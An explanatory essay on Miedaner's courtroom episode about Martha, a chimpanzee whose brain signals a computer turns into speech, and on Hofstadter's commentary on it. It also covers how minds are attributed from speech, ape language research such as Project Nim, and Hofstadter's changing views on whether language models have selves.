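# Miedaner's "The Soul of Martha, a Beast" and Attributing a Mind to a Speaking Animal

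## The novel, the courtroom scene and the talking device

"The Soul of Martha, a Beast" is a short episode from Terrel Miedaner's 1977 science-fiction novel *The Soul of Anna Klane*. A scientist brings a chimpanzee named Martha into a courtroom, where a computer turns her brain activity into spoken English. She chats with the lawyers and the judge, charms nearly everyone, and dies in the scientist's arms after he feeds her a piece of poisoned candy. Douglas Hofstadter, a researcher in artificial intelligence, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reprinted the episode in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981), with a commentary by Hofstadter.

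The episode depends on attributing a mind, which means concluding from what a creature or machine does or says that it thinks or feels. People do this to one another all the time without noticing. It takes more care with Martha, because a machine stands between her brain and every word the court hears.

### A trial about a soul

Martha is a minor witness in the trial of Anatol Klane, a scientist with metaphysical interests who has taught his ten-year-old daughter Anna an extraordinary degree of mental control. In the plot summary by Kirkus Reviews (1977), which mistakenly calls the girl Amy, Klane becomes convinced that she has a brain tumour and backs her plan to shrivel it herself by constricting the arteries. State agencies intervene and impose surgery. The operation removes her mind or soul along with the tumour, and an ordinary child wakes up. Klane directs what is left of Anna to kill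 herself, and the state tries him for murder.

His defence is that Anna was already dead. This works only if "soul" means something in a person that is distinct from the brain and can leave it, which is how Miedaner uses the word. A looser sense would not be enough, since a girl who has only lost her gifts is still a girl. According to a reader's Amazon review of *The Soul of Anna Klane*, Anna speaks articulately after the operation and gets on well with her caretakers, although some of her own earlier creations now mystify her. This makes the lawyer's job even harder, because he must persuade a court that a child can talk and behave like a person when the person has gone.

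Kirkus Reviews complained of "atrophied characters and glutinous prose" and found only a few lively moments in the courtroom dialogue. Other reviewers in 1977 were mostly lukewarm, but the book earned more than $70,000 in royalties over three years, according to Judge Fay of the United States Tax Court, who had to decide in 1983 who owed tax on them.

The same tax opinion is good evidence of Miedaner's purpose in writing the book. Miedaner had a degree in mathematics and electrical engineering, and worked for a university space astronomy laboratory and then as a systems analyst at the Kitt Peak observatory near Tucson. According to Fay, Miedaner had felt since high school that a Catholic upbringing and a scientific education were in conflict, and wrote several nonfiction manuscripts on the nature of man, but no publisher accepted them. The novel was another way to convey those ideas. Fay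 described it as an attempt to explain human existence through "a complex mathematical religious philosophy" in terms an average person could follow. The separable soul was probably more than a plot device, since Miedaner seems to have believed in something like it.

### Martha in the witness box

The episode comes from chapter 13. In Miedaner's (1977) *The Soul of Martha, a Beast*, the defence attorney, Jason Hunt, calls Alexander Belinsky, a professor of animal psychology, and asks permission for a demonstration. Morrison, the prosecutor, has no objection. Judge Feinman has reservations but allows it, then starts to regret this when a student assistant leads in a chimpanzee. The crowd frightens the chimpanzee until she sees Belinsky and jumps into the witness box to be with him.

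Belinsky begins by explaining that psychologists had long assumed apes lacked the brains for language. In the early 1960s some of them blamed the vocal apparatus instead, and tried teaching chimpanzees with coloured cards, keyboards and sign language. The animals had some success, but interest fell away after an undergraduate wrote a computer program that could duplicate everything the cleverest chimpanzee had achieved. Belinsky thought the earlier experimenters had bypassed too much, because having the animals use their hands avoided both the throat and the part of the brain that chimpanzees use for their natural calls. Belinsky therefore put electrodes into that part and connected them to a computer.

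Belinsky plugs a cable into a socket in Martha's skull and turns on the sound. A female voice from a loudspeaker says, "Hello! Hello! I Martha Martha Happy Chimp," while Martha opens and closes her mouth in imitation of speech. Belinsky keeps a switch in his hand because otherwise nobody else would have a chance to speak. Martha gives her age as three and identifies Belinsky. When he gestures at the packed courtroom, she calls the people there nice.

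Hunt asks whether Martha is intelligent in the human sense. Belinsky believes so, but says that to form an opinion Hunt would have to treat her like a human, talk to her and play with her. He has brought a red box of her favourite playthings for this purpose. Morrison objects, mainly because the judge seems to expect it, and Hunt replies that the testimony is relevant, "as will become clear."

The first thing out of the toy box is a cigar. Martha calls it bad and holds her nose. When Hunt asks what an old cigar is doing in her toy box, she answers "What? What", and Belinsky advises using key words and short verbs. Hunt then asks, "Does Martha eat cigar?" She replies, "No eat Cigar," and adds that one eats food and smokes cigars.

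Morrison's turn goes badly. With obvious discomfort, he takes a teddy bear out of the box and asks Martha to name it. She panics, calls him a bad man and begs Belinsky to help her keep the bear. Belinsky cuts off the sound and explains that Martha detects hostility. Judge Feinman then asks to try. He asks Martha if she is hungry, offers candy, and hands her a banana. Afterwards she thanks him and asks for the candy too. She gets it, but before eating it she points at Belinsky's switch to show that she wants to be heard, and asks for the cigar. She sniffs it and gives it back, apparently inviting the judge to eat it. A few minutes later she has joined him on the bench, and Hunt has to interrupt them to get on with the case.

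Belinsky's conclusions fit the demonstration. He says Martha's mind differs from a human one "only in degree", and he would not draw a clear line between the two. He compares her, in the crude vocabulary of the period, with people who have intellectual disabilities, and ranks her above some of them.

Hunt hesitates before his next question. He and Belinsky have planned what follows but could not rehearse it, and Hunt is not sure he wants it to happen. He asks whether this humanlike intelligence merits humanlike treatment. Belinsky says it does not. He explains that laboratory animals get decent care, but their value lies in their experimental potential, and Martha now costs more to keep than she is worth. The laboratory will destroy her soon. He prefers to hide poison in a favourite food and give it without warning, so that the animal never has to fear its death. He takes a piece of candy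 from his pocket as he says this, and Hunt asks him to demonstrate.

Feinman understands too late to stop it. Belinsky has always left the killing to assistants. As Martha bites, he thinks of a new experiment and turns on the sound. The loudspeaker produces "Candy Candy Thank you Belinsky Happy Happy Martha." She stiffens and dies. Then the loudspeaker produces "Hurt Martha Hurt Martha" and, after two seconds of silence, "Why Why Why Why". The episode ends when Belinsky's switch clicks off.

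The anthology's excerpt ends there, without showing what Hunt meant to prove. One guess is that Hunt wanted to show that intelligence is not what makes a killing murder. Hunt has just obtained expert testimony that Martha has a mind of the human kind, and has then had the expert kill her as a matter of laboratory routine. The jury would then need another criterion for murder, and the defence could offer the soul, which it says Anna had already lost. This reading would fit the order of Hunt's questions rather well. It would also make the killing of Martha part of an argument for a sharp division between creatures with souls and creatures without them, though the scene hardly feels that way when read alone.

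### How the device makes words

The cable carries signals from seven electrodes to what Belinsky calls a small computer. This decoder matches each pattern of electrode activity to an English word and sends the word to a voice synthesiser. Martha does not know that she is activating electrodes, but she hears the synthesiser's output and has learned from that feedback to produce the word she wants.

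Belinsky never specifies that an electrode is simply on or off, but his figures work out exactly if it is. Each electrode then doubles the number of possible patterns, so seven give 2⁷ = 128. Martha has learned 53 of them as words, about 41%. The best animal in the laboratory has nine electrodes, which give 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and has learned 407, or about 79%. Martha still has 75 patterns to spare, so her vocabulary is limited by learning rather than by her equipment.

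One of the 128 patterns has every electrode off. It would make sense to reserve that pattern for silence, leaving 127 words, but Miedaner gives 128. Perhaps this is just a round number in a novel, though a decoder with no pattern for silence would fit Belinsky's description of an animal who talks almost without ceasing.

Martha chooses the words, their timing and their order. The decoder supplies the English, and the synthesiser supplies a pleasant adult voice that never stumbles over a consonant. Belinsky admits that she is deficient in grammar, the rules for combining words so that their arrangement affects their meaning. Listeners fill in much of it themselves. When she returns the cigar, she says "Nice Nice Man Eat Belinsky Cigar". Since she has already told Hunt that cigars are for smoking, this could be a joke, a muddle, or a string of things that were on her mind, and the words alone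 are not enough to tell which.

The most revealing moment comes while Martha is eating the banana with her device muted. Belinsky briefly switches on the sound, and the court hears part of an endless "Happy Martha", which seems to startle her. The decoder has been producing words all along, with no listener and apparently without her meaning to say anything. This is fairly good evidence of feeling, since she had no audience to please and nothing to gain, but poor evidence of speech, because speakers are not usually surprised to hear themselves. The decoder turns whatever activity it finds into words, whether or not she intends to speak.

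### The last words

That matters a great deal after Martha dies. The narrator treats the two final outbursts differently. "Hurt Martha Hurt Martha" follows a last sensory discharge in her body, so it has at least a causal connection to something that happened to her. The four whys come from "randomly triggered neural discharges" that no longer have anything to do with the animal.

A word that comes up four times running does not sound random. Some arithmetic shows how far to trust that impression; it is purely an illustration, and nothing in the story depends on it. Suppose that the dying brain sets the electrodes at random, that all 128 patterns are equally likely, and that one of them stands for "why". The chance of getting "why" once is 1 in 128. If the brain picked a fresh pattern for each word, the chance of getting it four times in a row would be

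(1/128)⁴ = 1/268,435,456.

But there is no particular reason to assume a fresh pattern each time. If the electrodes settle on one pattern, the decoder keeps producing the same word. The chance of four whys is then the same as the chance of one, 1 in 128, which is about two million times higher than if each pattern were fresh. So the repetition, which makes the ending sound so insistent, is almost no evidence that somebody is asking. It doesn't count against the idea either, since Martha doubled her words all through the hearing.

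The coincidence was less unlikely than 1 in 128, because "help", "Belinsky" or "bad" would have shaken the court just as badly. If ten of the 128 words would have sounded like a plea or an accusation (ten is a guess), a stuck pattern had roughly a 1 in 13 chance of producing one of them.

It is also doubtful that "why" was one of Martha's words. She uses twenty-seven different words in the scene before she dies, counting "thank you" as one, and neither "hurt" nor "why" is among them. If the decoder has a word for every pattern, a random pattern is more likely to produce one of the 75 words she never learned than one of the 53 she did. Martha also could not cope with a question about what a cigar was doing in a box, so asking the reason for her own death would be a large advance.

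If the narrator is right, the last words show that the decoder can produce an apt and moving English word when nobody is speaking, and they show nothing about Martha's mind. This also bears on her earlier speech, which the same decoder produced, but it does not cancel that evidence. When she was alive, her words kept fitting what was happening around her. She rejected the cigar, corrected Hunt about what one does with it, and pointed at the switch when she had something to say. A stuck circuit could not have kept producing fitting replies through several minutes of questions from four men. The case for attributing a mind to Martha rests on those many replies, and a single word after her death can add very little to it.

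There is no independent evidence against the narrator's account, though a reader could still refuse to believe it. The narrator does concede that brain death is not immediate, and two seconds is not long. But the narrator also says flatly that Martha sensed the judge's affection and returned it, and a narrator so ready to credit her with feelings would have little motive to withhold the last one.

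Readers still hear a question, partly because the same voice has been Martha's for several pages and it is hard to stop hearing her when the narrator instructs them to. The word also comes directly after she has thanked the man who was killing her, when "why" is exactly what the reader wants to ask. Miedaner encourages this reading. He calls the discharges random, but in the same sentence describes them as a signal to "the world of men", and in the closing line he refers to what has happened as testimony. He also chose the word himself, so its place in the story isn't random. Even Hofstadter, in his commentary, writes of the "cry of the dying chimp", though he does call the cry noncomprehending.

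The people in the courtroom have less information than the reader because they hear the loudspeaker but have no narrator. Nothing they can hear distinguishes the four whys from the thanks a few seconds earlier.

### From the novel to *The Mind's I*

The anthology that reprinted Martha's story grew out of conversations between its two editors in Palo Alto in 1980, when Dennett held a fellowship at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. Hofstadter and Dennett (1981) explained in their *Preface* that they wanted to jolt people, both those with a hard-nosed scientific outlook and those with a religious vision of the soul, more than they wanted to answer the big questions about mind and self. The book contains twenty-seven stories, essays and dialogues, and all but the last come with "Reflections" by one or both editors.

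Martha appears in the part of *The Mind's I* called "Soul Searching". According to the contents list in book excerptise's reading notes, the episode starts on page 100 and its Reflections on page 106. The part opens with the paper in which Alan Turing proposed what is now called the Turing test, which judges whether a machine thinks by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. A second excerpt from Miedaner's novel, about a small machine, comes directly after Martha's episode. Placed among these pieces, without Klane, his daughter or the murder charge, Martha looks like one more case in a series about what talk and behaviour reveal.

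Comments signed "Terrel" and "Terrel Miedaner" under an online transcription of the episode object to Hofstadter's use of the material. The commenter recalls a private conversation over a few beers in Tucson in which Hofstadter supposedly admitted to having used it "entirely out of context" to do away with any distinction between the human brain and the human soul. The commenter adds that the novel had the opposite purpose.

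The commenter's identity is unconfirmed. Tucson fits, since Fay places Miedaner there, but anyone could have read that in the published court opinion. The comment is the only evidence for Hofstadter's admission, but the disagreement does not depend on who wrote it. The novel's plot requires a soul that can leave a working brain behind, and Fay's account suggests that Miedaner believed in such a soul. Hofstadter uses "soul" for the inner, feeling side of a being, which comes in degrees and needs no immaterial substance. On that view it makes sense to ask how much soul Martha has. Klane's defence leaves no room for degrees, because it requires Anna's soul to have been either present or gone.

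## Hofstadter's commentary: can speech measure a soul?

Hofstadter signed the Reflections on Miedaner's episode in *The Mind's I* alone, without his co-editor Dennett. They are short and consist largely of questions. They open with Samuel Pepys's diary entry for 24 August 1661, in which Pepys describes going to see a "great baboone" that a captain had brought from Guinea. Pepys believed that it already understood a good deal of English and thought it might learn to speak or make signs, so the idea behind Belinsky's project was already old by 1977.

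### From grammar to soul

Hofstadter acknowledges the reader's sympathy for Martha, then asks how plausible she is. Apes can learn several hundred vocabulary items and sometimes produce ingenious compounds. He finds much weaker evidence that they learn grammar, and suspects that they may just put words side by side. Some people think this severely limits the ideas an ape can express. The linguist Noam Chomsky went further and held that the essence of being human is an innate grammar, which all human languages share at a deep level. Apes might also produce signs for the rewards, without grasping what the signs stand for. Hofstadter takes this possibility seriously because students in an experiment did much the same with plastic chips, but he considers the debate far from settled.

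He then puts the science aside, because he thinks the story raises good moral questions however realistic it is. He distinguishes mind (intellect) from soul (emotionality) and asks whether one can exist without the other. He says that the justification for killing Martha is that she is less "valuable" than a human being, and that this must somehow be code for her having less of a soul. Since the court has mostly examined her intellect, he asks whether degree of intellect indicates degree of soul, and whether people with intellectual disabilities or dementia have smaller souls. Without answering, he quotes the music critic James Huneker, who warned "small souled men" off a Chopin étude, and finds the remark snobbish but partly true. He then asks who will provide the "soul meter" and suggests the Turing test as a candidate.

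Passing for a person in conversation is a poor measure of a soul, at least for Martha. With her few dozen words and hardly any grammar, she could not pass for more than a sentence or two, and an infant would fail even sooner. Yet Hofstadter writes that some qualities of her soul come through "loud and clear" in what she says. If he is right, a speaker can fail the test badly and still reveal a soul by speaking, so we can conclude very little from a failure. What a pass would show is harder to say, and Hofstadter had to face that question forty years later. A weaker version of his idea seems fine, that speech is one source of evidence about feeling rather than a test with a pass mark. He is wary even of this, since he goes on to list the features that make Martha appealing and warns that the companion story will exploit them.

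### What Belinsky would have to believe

The step from value to soul is the weakest one in the commentary. In Miedaner, Belinsky complains that Martha's only value is experimental and no longer covers her upkeep, which one could also say of lab equipment. He never says that she is worth less than a human being. Hofstadter is guessing at what somebody would have to believe to make Belinsky's complaint. His guess is reasonable, but other beliefs would also explain it.

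Martha's speech could show intelligence, and her reply that one smokes cigars and eats food is decent evidence of that. It could show feeling, as when she calls for help because Morrison has her bear. One might also hope that it would show moral status, meaning that she counts morally for her own sake and can be wronged.

Speech is much weaker evidence of moral status. Martha never asks for her life because Belinsky is careful to keep her from knowing it is in danger. If she had found out and said "No kill Martha", the court would have learned that she understood the threat and wanted to live. But whether that gives anyone a duty to spare her is a moral question, which she could not settle by saying more. Newborn babies cannot speak, yet hardly anyone concludes that it is all right to kill them.

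Belinsky openly grants Martha intelligence. He doesn't say outright that she has feelings, but he acts as if she does, since he takes some trouble to keep her from being afraid. Yet he denies that she has any claim to be spared. If her value lay only in experiments, her fear would hardly matter once they were over, so he probably doesn't mean "only". His position would be more coherent if he held that Martha's suffering matters but her continued life does not.

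That position needs a further premise, perhaps that a painless death does no harm to a creature that cannot foresee its own future. Martha doesn't clearly fit this premise, because she does look ahead a little: she has barely finished the banana when she asks for the candy. The premise would also permit the painless killing of human infants, which Belinsky would presumably reject. To avoid that result, he needs a property that every human being has and Martha lacks, and he has to explain why it makes killing wrong. The property could be membership in the human species, or a soul that can leave the brain, if only humans have one. Hofstadter's kind of soul comes in degrees, so it would work only with a cut-off, and Belinsky has just refused to draw a clear line between Martha's mentality and ours.

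Belinsky's comparison of Martha with disabled people makes this worse for him. In the story he uses it to show how clever she is, but today it works better as an argument about consistency. Some people with profound intellectual disabilities do no better than Martha on the abilities by which he judges her, yet nobody may kill them to save the cost of their care. If intelligence decides who may be killed, anyone who would kill Martha but protect them is applying that rule inconsistently.

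The argument requires only that some human beings, including infants, have no more of the relevant ability than Martha has. It does not depend on Belinsky's ranking, which the demonstration doesn't support, because many of the people he places level with Martha speak in full sentences and know far more than 53 words. People usually make the argument to raise the animal's standing, and it doesn't have to lower any human's.

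One reply is that people owe each other protection as members of human families and communities, whatever their abilities. A woman who cannot speak is still somebody's daughter. But I don't think this reply helps Belinsky, because it explains why a court must protect the woman without explaining why it owes Martha nothing. Martha has lived among people too, and she is sitting next to the judge shortly before she dies.

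### Older arguments about talking animals

René Descartes treated speech as a test of reason. In part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagined a machine that cries out that it hurts when someone touches it, but he held that no machine could arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human can. He thought animals also failed this test, although magpies and parrots can pronounce words, and concluded that they have no reason at all. By this standard, "Hurt Martha" would prove nothing, but her answers about the cigar would seriously challenge his conclusion about animals.

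John Locke was more interested in what to call a talking animal. In book II, chapter 27 of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he repeated a report of a Brazilian parrot that answered a prince's questions and said it looked after chickens. Locke argued that such a creature would be a rational parrot, not a man. He used "person" to mean a thinking being that can consider itself as itself, so the right kind of speech could be evidence that Martha is a person even though she is a chimpanzee.

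In *Man a Machine* (1747), the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie proposed teaching a young ape to speak by the methods teachers used with deaf pupils, and expected the result to be "a little gentleman". He thought speech came from bodily organisation and education, so an ape who learned it would show that human minds can be explained without a special ingredient. Belinsky's view is similar.

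Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. This is commonly read to mean that words get their meaning from a way of life, and ours is too unlike a lion's. Dennett replied in *Kinds of Minds* (1996) that we could understand the lion with the usual effort of translation, but would learn almost nothing about ordinary lions, because language would have changed this one's mind so much. The court does understand Martha, which favours Dennett, though she grew up with people and their toys and so shares some of our way of life. If Dennett is right, her speech is good evidence about her own mind but poor evidence about the minds of chimpanzees who never had a decoder.

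These arguments concern reason, personhood or understanding. Hofstadter suggests instead that language might measure a being's emotional side, and none of the four older texts gives that idea much support.

### Souls in hunekers

Hofstadter gave a fuller answer a quarter of a century later, in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). By then he used "soul", "I" and "consciousness" as near-synonyms. He thinks a soul arises when a brain has a rich enough set of concepts and applies them to itself. The brain builds a model of itself, acts, perceives the results and updates the model, and the "I" grows out of this "strange loop". This happens to different degrees because some brains have richer sets of concepts than others. A mosquito probably has no concepts, whereas a dog knows that a certain paw is its own. Humans can build concepts out of other concepts without limit, such as "parent" from "mother"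 and "father", and then "grandmother" from "parent".

In 1981 Hofstadter reported the view that without grammar there is a ceiling on the ideas an ape can express. By 2007 he thought human souls were bigger, in large part because human concepts have no ceiling. He now roughly agreed that a greater intellect goes with a greater soul, provided that intellect means the ability to form concepts, including concepts of oneself. Martha would get some credit for opening with "I Martha", although that is the only "I" in the words Miedaner gives her.

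Hofstadter even proposed a unit of soul, the huneker. Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind* (2007) summarises the scale as running from a tiny fraction of a huneker for a mosquito to 100 for an average human and perhaps 200 for Gandhi. Hofstadter put the mosquito at one ten-billionth of a huneker, or about a trillionth of a human soul, and admitted he was being flippant.

Hofstadter named the unit after Huneker, the critic he had quoted in 1981, but the quotation changed. In an online transcription of the earlier commentary, Huneker tells small-souled men to "avoid" the first étude of Chopin's Opus 25. In the 2007 book, he says they "should not attempt" the eleventh, a very difficult piece often called the "Winter Wind". The later version makes much better sense as a warning to pianists. The transcription is full of typing errors, so the missing digit may not be Hofstadter's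 mistake. In both versions, Huneker's point is that agile fingers are not enough.

Hofstadter does not accept that lives can be traded according to their scores on his scale. He gives a two-year-old child and a pet dog the same rough score, "just a handful of hunekers". If a handful is five and hunekers could be added up and traded, twenty toddlers would be worth one adult, and a toddler would be worth one dog. Yet when asked, in effect, whether he would sooner kill the two-year-old than a twenty-year-old, he says no. He respects the child's potential for a larger soul, and says that evolution has built him to respond to its cuteness. These reasons have little to do with how much soul the child has now, so he no longer equates lesser value with less soul. Potential would not protect Martha, who has probably learned about as much as she is going to, or an adult with a severe disability.

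Hofstadter's own habits show how hard it is to live by such a scale. At fifteen he had a summer job in a physiology laboratory at Stanford, and he fainted when a graduate student asked him to fetch two guinea pigs for an experiment. He later gave up meat, went back to it, and wavered for years. By his late thirties he had decided that people could sacrifice small enough souls for the desires of larger ones, and he drew the line at mammals. He had attributed nearly the same premise to Martha's killer, though his own cut-off would have saved her. While revising the 2007 chapter he became uncomfortable with the line and stopped eating chicken and fish as well. When he asks what gives "word-users" the right to decide whether wordless creatures live, he answers that might makes right, and doesn't claim that having words earns us that right.

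He also answered his old question about dementia. He believed that Ronald Reagan, who had Alzheimer's disease, was essentially "all gone" years before his body died. This is close to Klane's defence of killing what remained of Anna, except that Hofstadter's kind of soul fades with the brain and does not go elsewhere. In a drawing of degrees of consciousness, which included no apes, he put people with intellectual disabilities, brain damage or dementia below other adults and above dogs.

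Morville, in *I Am (Not) A Strange Loop* (2025), called this ranking offensive and thought it a mistake to conflate intelligence and language with self and soul. His alternative is "I feel, therefore I am". This is a good objection about feeling, because being slow with words is no evidence of feeling less pain. It may not refute Hofstadter's whole theory, since he means more than raw sensation by a soul. But in that case, Belinsky cannot judge how much the poison hurts from the size of a soul.

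Another objection is that Hofstadter never settled whether animals have small souls or none. *Going loopy over consciousness*, a July 2007 review in Physics World, quotes him on both sides. The reviewer thought humans and animals differ in kind, because human thought can extend to anything and animals cannot create new meanings. If so, no number of extra electrodes would have made Martha a small person. The reviewer also asked why a love of Bach should count as evidence of a large soul, and found no argument for it.

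In a passage that Morville quotes, Hofstadter suggests a better sign of consciousness than musical taste. He says the most reliable sign is probably having a conscience, in the sense of caring about doing right by other beings. Unlike in the Turing test, a tester would have to watch how a creature treats others, and fluent talk about kindness would count for little. Martha's returning the judge's affection would be weak evidence of a conscience, while Belinsky's behaviour in the witness box would count against him.

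### Fluent programs

If a soul depends on the loop behind the words, then something could talk well without having one. This was mostly a thought experiment in 1981, but by 2022 Hofstadter was testing GPT-3, a text-generating program from OpenAI. He and a colleague, David Bender, asked it absurd questions, and he reported the results in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. GPT-3 replied that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and gave a date for the second time someone transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Hofstadter called the program "cluelessly clueless" because it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He thought a conscious system would have to know itself about as well as people know themselves, and that this was at least decades away.

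Martha does rather well by comparison. When Hunt asks her something too complicated, she says "What? What". She could just be echoing the first word of his question, but if she means it, she has noticed that she doesn't understand. GPT-3 failed to do this despite its far larger vocabulary, but the weakness was specific to that program, and later ones improved quickly.

Hofstadter's confidence did not last. In an interview posted in June 2023, with a transcript in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that with systems such as GPT-4 it felt as if there was something that "merits the word 'I'". He worried that machines were already becoming at least partly fledged selves. After decades of work on loops, he had been astonished that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. Mill (2023), in *Hofstadter on LLMs*, quotes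 an angry essay in which Hofstadter called such models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they flood the world with fakery. A reader had sent him a piece that one of them had written in Hofstadter's voice.

His most recent statement on the question, a letter to a reader who thought a chatbot had become conscious, is more sceptical still. It was published in Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* on 9 July 2025 (the date given in Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious*). Hofstadter had received dozens of similar emails, full of chatbot prose about recursion and awakening. He found no genuine thinking in it: "The glibness is the giveaway." The programs had been trained on thousands of science-fiction stories about conscious robots, so it was unsurprising that they could sound like one. He warned his correspondent about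 the Eliza effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding because of its words, named after a simple chatbot of the 1960s. Being an "I", he wrote, involves experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy and a fear of death.

In the letter, Hofstadter judges the passages people had sent him, but he doesn't prove that a language program could never have a self. He was also still impressed by what AI can do. A few weeks earlier he had told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that today's AI as a whole still frightened him, and that his 2007 book contained the essence of an explanation of "I". His fear is consistent with the letter, since a machine may be dangerously capable whether or not it feels anything.

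He also still thinks that the right words could reveal a mind. With the letter he enclosed an older piece of his own about an imaginary program, to show what sort of conversation would persuade him. But he relies on his own judgment to recognise the right words, and that judgment was rather different two years before, which is a problem for anyone who wants a soul meter. It is also odd that he was generous to Martha, whose syntax charmed him, but is put off by the polish of chatbots. A better reason to treat them differently is that Martha has a body, gets hungry and panics about a bear, and her words are connected to all of this, whereas a chatbot can produce the same words because people have written them down.

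By September 2026 the fluent programs were much stronger. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) argued that they had refuted an idea many readers took from Hofstadter's earlier book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that self-reference was the secret of intelligence. Engineers had achieved what Aaronson calls "true conversational intelligence" without having to build strange loops into the programs. A follower of Hofstadter could answer that a loop emerges during training, and Aaronson concedes that Hofstadter never said engineers had to put one in by hand. But Aaronson doubts that anyone who had not grown up on the book would find this a useful way to think about the programs.

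Aaronson leaves open whether consciousness has something to do with self-reference. But if it does, conversation is a bad way to look for consciousness. The programs can talk about themselves better than most people can, and according to Aaronson they picked up this ability from the same training that taught them to talk about Pokémon.

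## What research on apes and a real court case show

Unlike a chatbot, apes in language experiments have bodies, appetites and moods to talk about, but very few words. Belinsky briefly describes to the court past attempts to give apes words, and most of this history comes from real research.

### The projects behind Belinsky's lecture

Early experimenters tried to teach chimpanzees to talk aloud, with almost no success. Around 1950 Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki in their home, and she learned to say about four words. In 1966 Allen and Beatrice Gardner began teaching an infant chimpanzee, Washoe, American Sign Language instead. At about the same time, David Premack began teaching a chimpanzee named Sarah with plastic chips of different shapes and colours, each standing for a word. A few years later Duane Rumbaugh's team gave another chimpanzee, Lana, a keyboard of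 artificial symbols connected to a computer. These are recognisably the sign language, coloured cards and keyboards that Belinsky mentions, though he dates them a few years too early.

Miedaner's vocabulary figures are realistic too. By the late 1970s, Francine Patterson had reported that a gorilla named Koko used more than 400 signs, about as many as the best animal in Belinsky's laboratory.

In the novel, an undergraduate's computer program ends interest in the subject. The real setback came in 1979, two years after the novel, from a psychologist who watched videotapes of his own chimpanzee.

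### Nim and his teachers

Herbert Terrace of Columbia University named the chimpanzee Neam Chimpsky, or Nim, after Noam Chomsky. Nim lived with human families from the age of two weeks, among people who signed to him and to each other. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) describes how his teachers whispered into a cassette recorder what he signed and whether he had done so spontaneously. They counted a sign as learned once three observers independently reported it and Nim then used it unprompted on five successive days. By September 1977 he had learned 125 signs.

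Nim's teachers logged 19,203 combinations of two or more signs between his 18th and 35th months, and these looked a lot like grammar. In two-sign combinations, Nim put a verb before "me" or "Nim" 788 times and after it only 158 times. Terrace and colleagues tested whether he simply preferred to make some signs first and others second. They predicted how often he would sign each of 124 kinds of pair, such as "me eat", by multiplying how often "me"-type signs came first by how often "eat"-type signs came second. The predictions had essentially no correlation (0.0036) with what Nim had done. From the teachers' notes alone, one could have made a decent case that Nim followed rules.

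However, Nim's utterances did not get longer between the ages of 26 and 45 months. They averaged around 1.6 signs, while hearing and deaf children who start with utterances of similar length soon produce much longer ones. In his longer utterances, Nim mostly repeated himself. His longest was sixteen signs, beginning "give orange me give eat orange" and continuing in much the same way. Miedaner got this right, as Martha's doubled words and loose strings of words are much closer to Nim's signing than to a child's speech.

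Terrace and colleagues then transcribed three and a half hours of video from nine sessions. Of the utterances in which Nim followed a teacher without a clear pause, 39.1% contained only signs the teacher had just made. For children at a comparable stage, the figure was 18%, and it fell to 2% as they got older. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the children's percentage covers all their utterances. But 87% of Nim's utterances followed a teacher's in this way, so at least 34% of all his utterances contained only the teacher's signs. He added something new to what the teacher had signed only 7.3% of the time, against 21.2% for the children, and he often signed while the teacher was still signing.

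Nobody on the project had noticed. Terrace later told Columbia Magazine that they had been so busy "focusing on the chimp that we weren't paying attention to the teacher."

Terrace and colleagues found the same pattern in films of other apes. Washoe's supporters had emphasized her signing "baby in my drink" about a doll in a cup. The film shows her teacher pointing to the doll and then to the cup, in English word order, after having just drilled her on a baby in a shoe. Only "my drink" came without prompting. Washoe was also famous for signing "water bird" at a swan, but somebody had asked her what she saw, and she may have named the water and then the bird.

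Martha does better than Nim by this standard. In her answer about the cigar, she reuses two of Hunt's words but adds several of her own, while Nim was particularly poor at adding anything new.

### Replies to Terrace

Some critics blamed the project rather than the ape. Nim had about sixty teachers in under four years, and many of his lessons were drills in a bare classroom. Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager later found that he signed more spontaneously and interrupted less when his human partner chatted with him instead of training him. This suggests that Nim was better at taking turns than he appeared in Terrace's tapes, but it doesn't show that he had grammar.

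The Washoe researchers had a better answer to the charge of prompting. They gave Washoe an infant, Loulis, to adopt, and for about five years the humans around him used no more than seven signs in his presence. He still picked up around fifty, which he must have learned mostly from other chimpanzees. *Apes, Darwinian Continuity, and the Law* (Fouts, 2004) relies on this work and on remote-camera recordings of the chimpanzees signing to one another with no person in the room to copy. But most of the signs were for everyday things like play, food and comfort, and an animal can use those signs well without grammar.

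Fouts, who worked with Washoe for decades, thinks the search for a dividing line is a mistake. He argues that if minds evolved gradually, they should differ in degree rather than kind, and he quotes his colleagues as saying they never sought "a means of breathing humanity into the soul of a beast." Belinsky holds the same view of Martha. This view is probably right as biology, but gradual evolution can produce a very large difference between two living species once the species between them have died out, so Nim's grammar still has to be measured.

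In *Ontogeny and Phylogeny of Language*, Charles Yang (2013) calculated how varied two-word combinations should be if a speaker freely combines words by a rule. Young children's combinations were as varied as the rule predicted, but Nim's were less so, which suggests that he relied on memorised pairs. In Columbia News' *Project Nim Revisited*, Terrace still held that Nim could not use words conversationally, let alone form sentences.

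### What the students with plastic chips showed

Terrace and colleagues suspected that Sarah and Lana had learned their sentences by rote. Lana could produce "please machine give apple", but there was little evidence that she understood "please" or could change much of the sentence beyond the name of the thing she wanted. Pigeons can also learn to peck four colours in a fixed order wherever the colours appear, and people don't interpret those pecks as words.

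The experiment on students that Hofstadter mentions raises the same suspicion. Its source is probably Eric Lenneberg's *A Neuropsychological Comparison between Man, Chimpanzee and Monkey* (1975). Lenneberg trained high-school students by methods close to Premack's, and they soon made fewer errors than Sarah had. Yet they thought they were solving puzzles, and they could not correctly translate any of their finished sentences into English.

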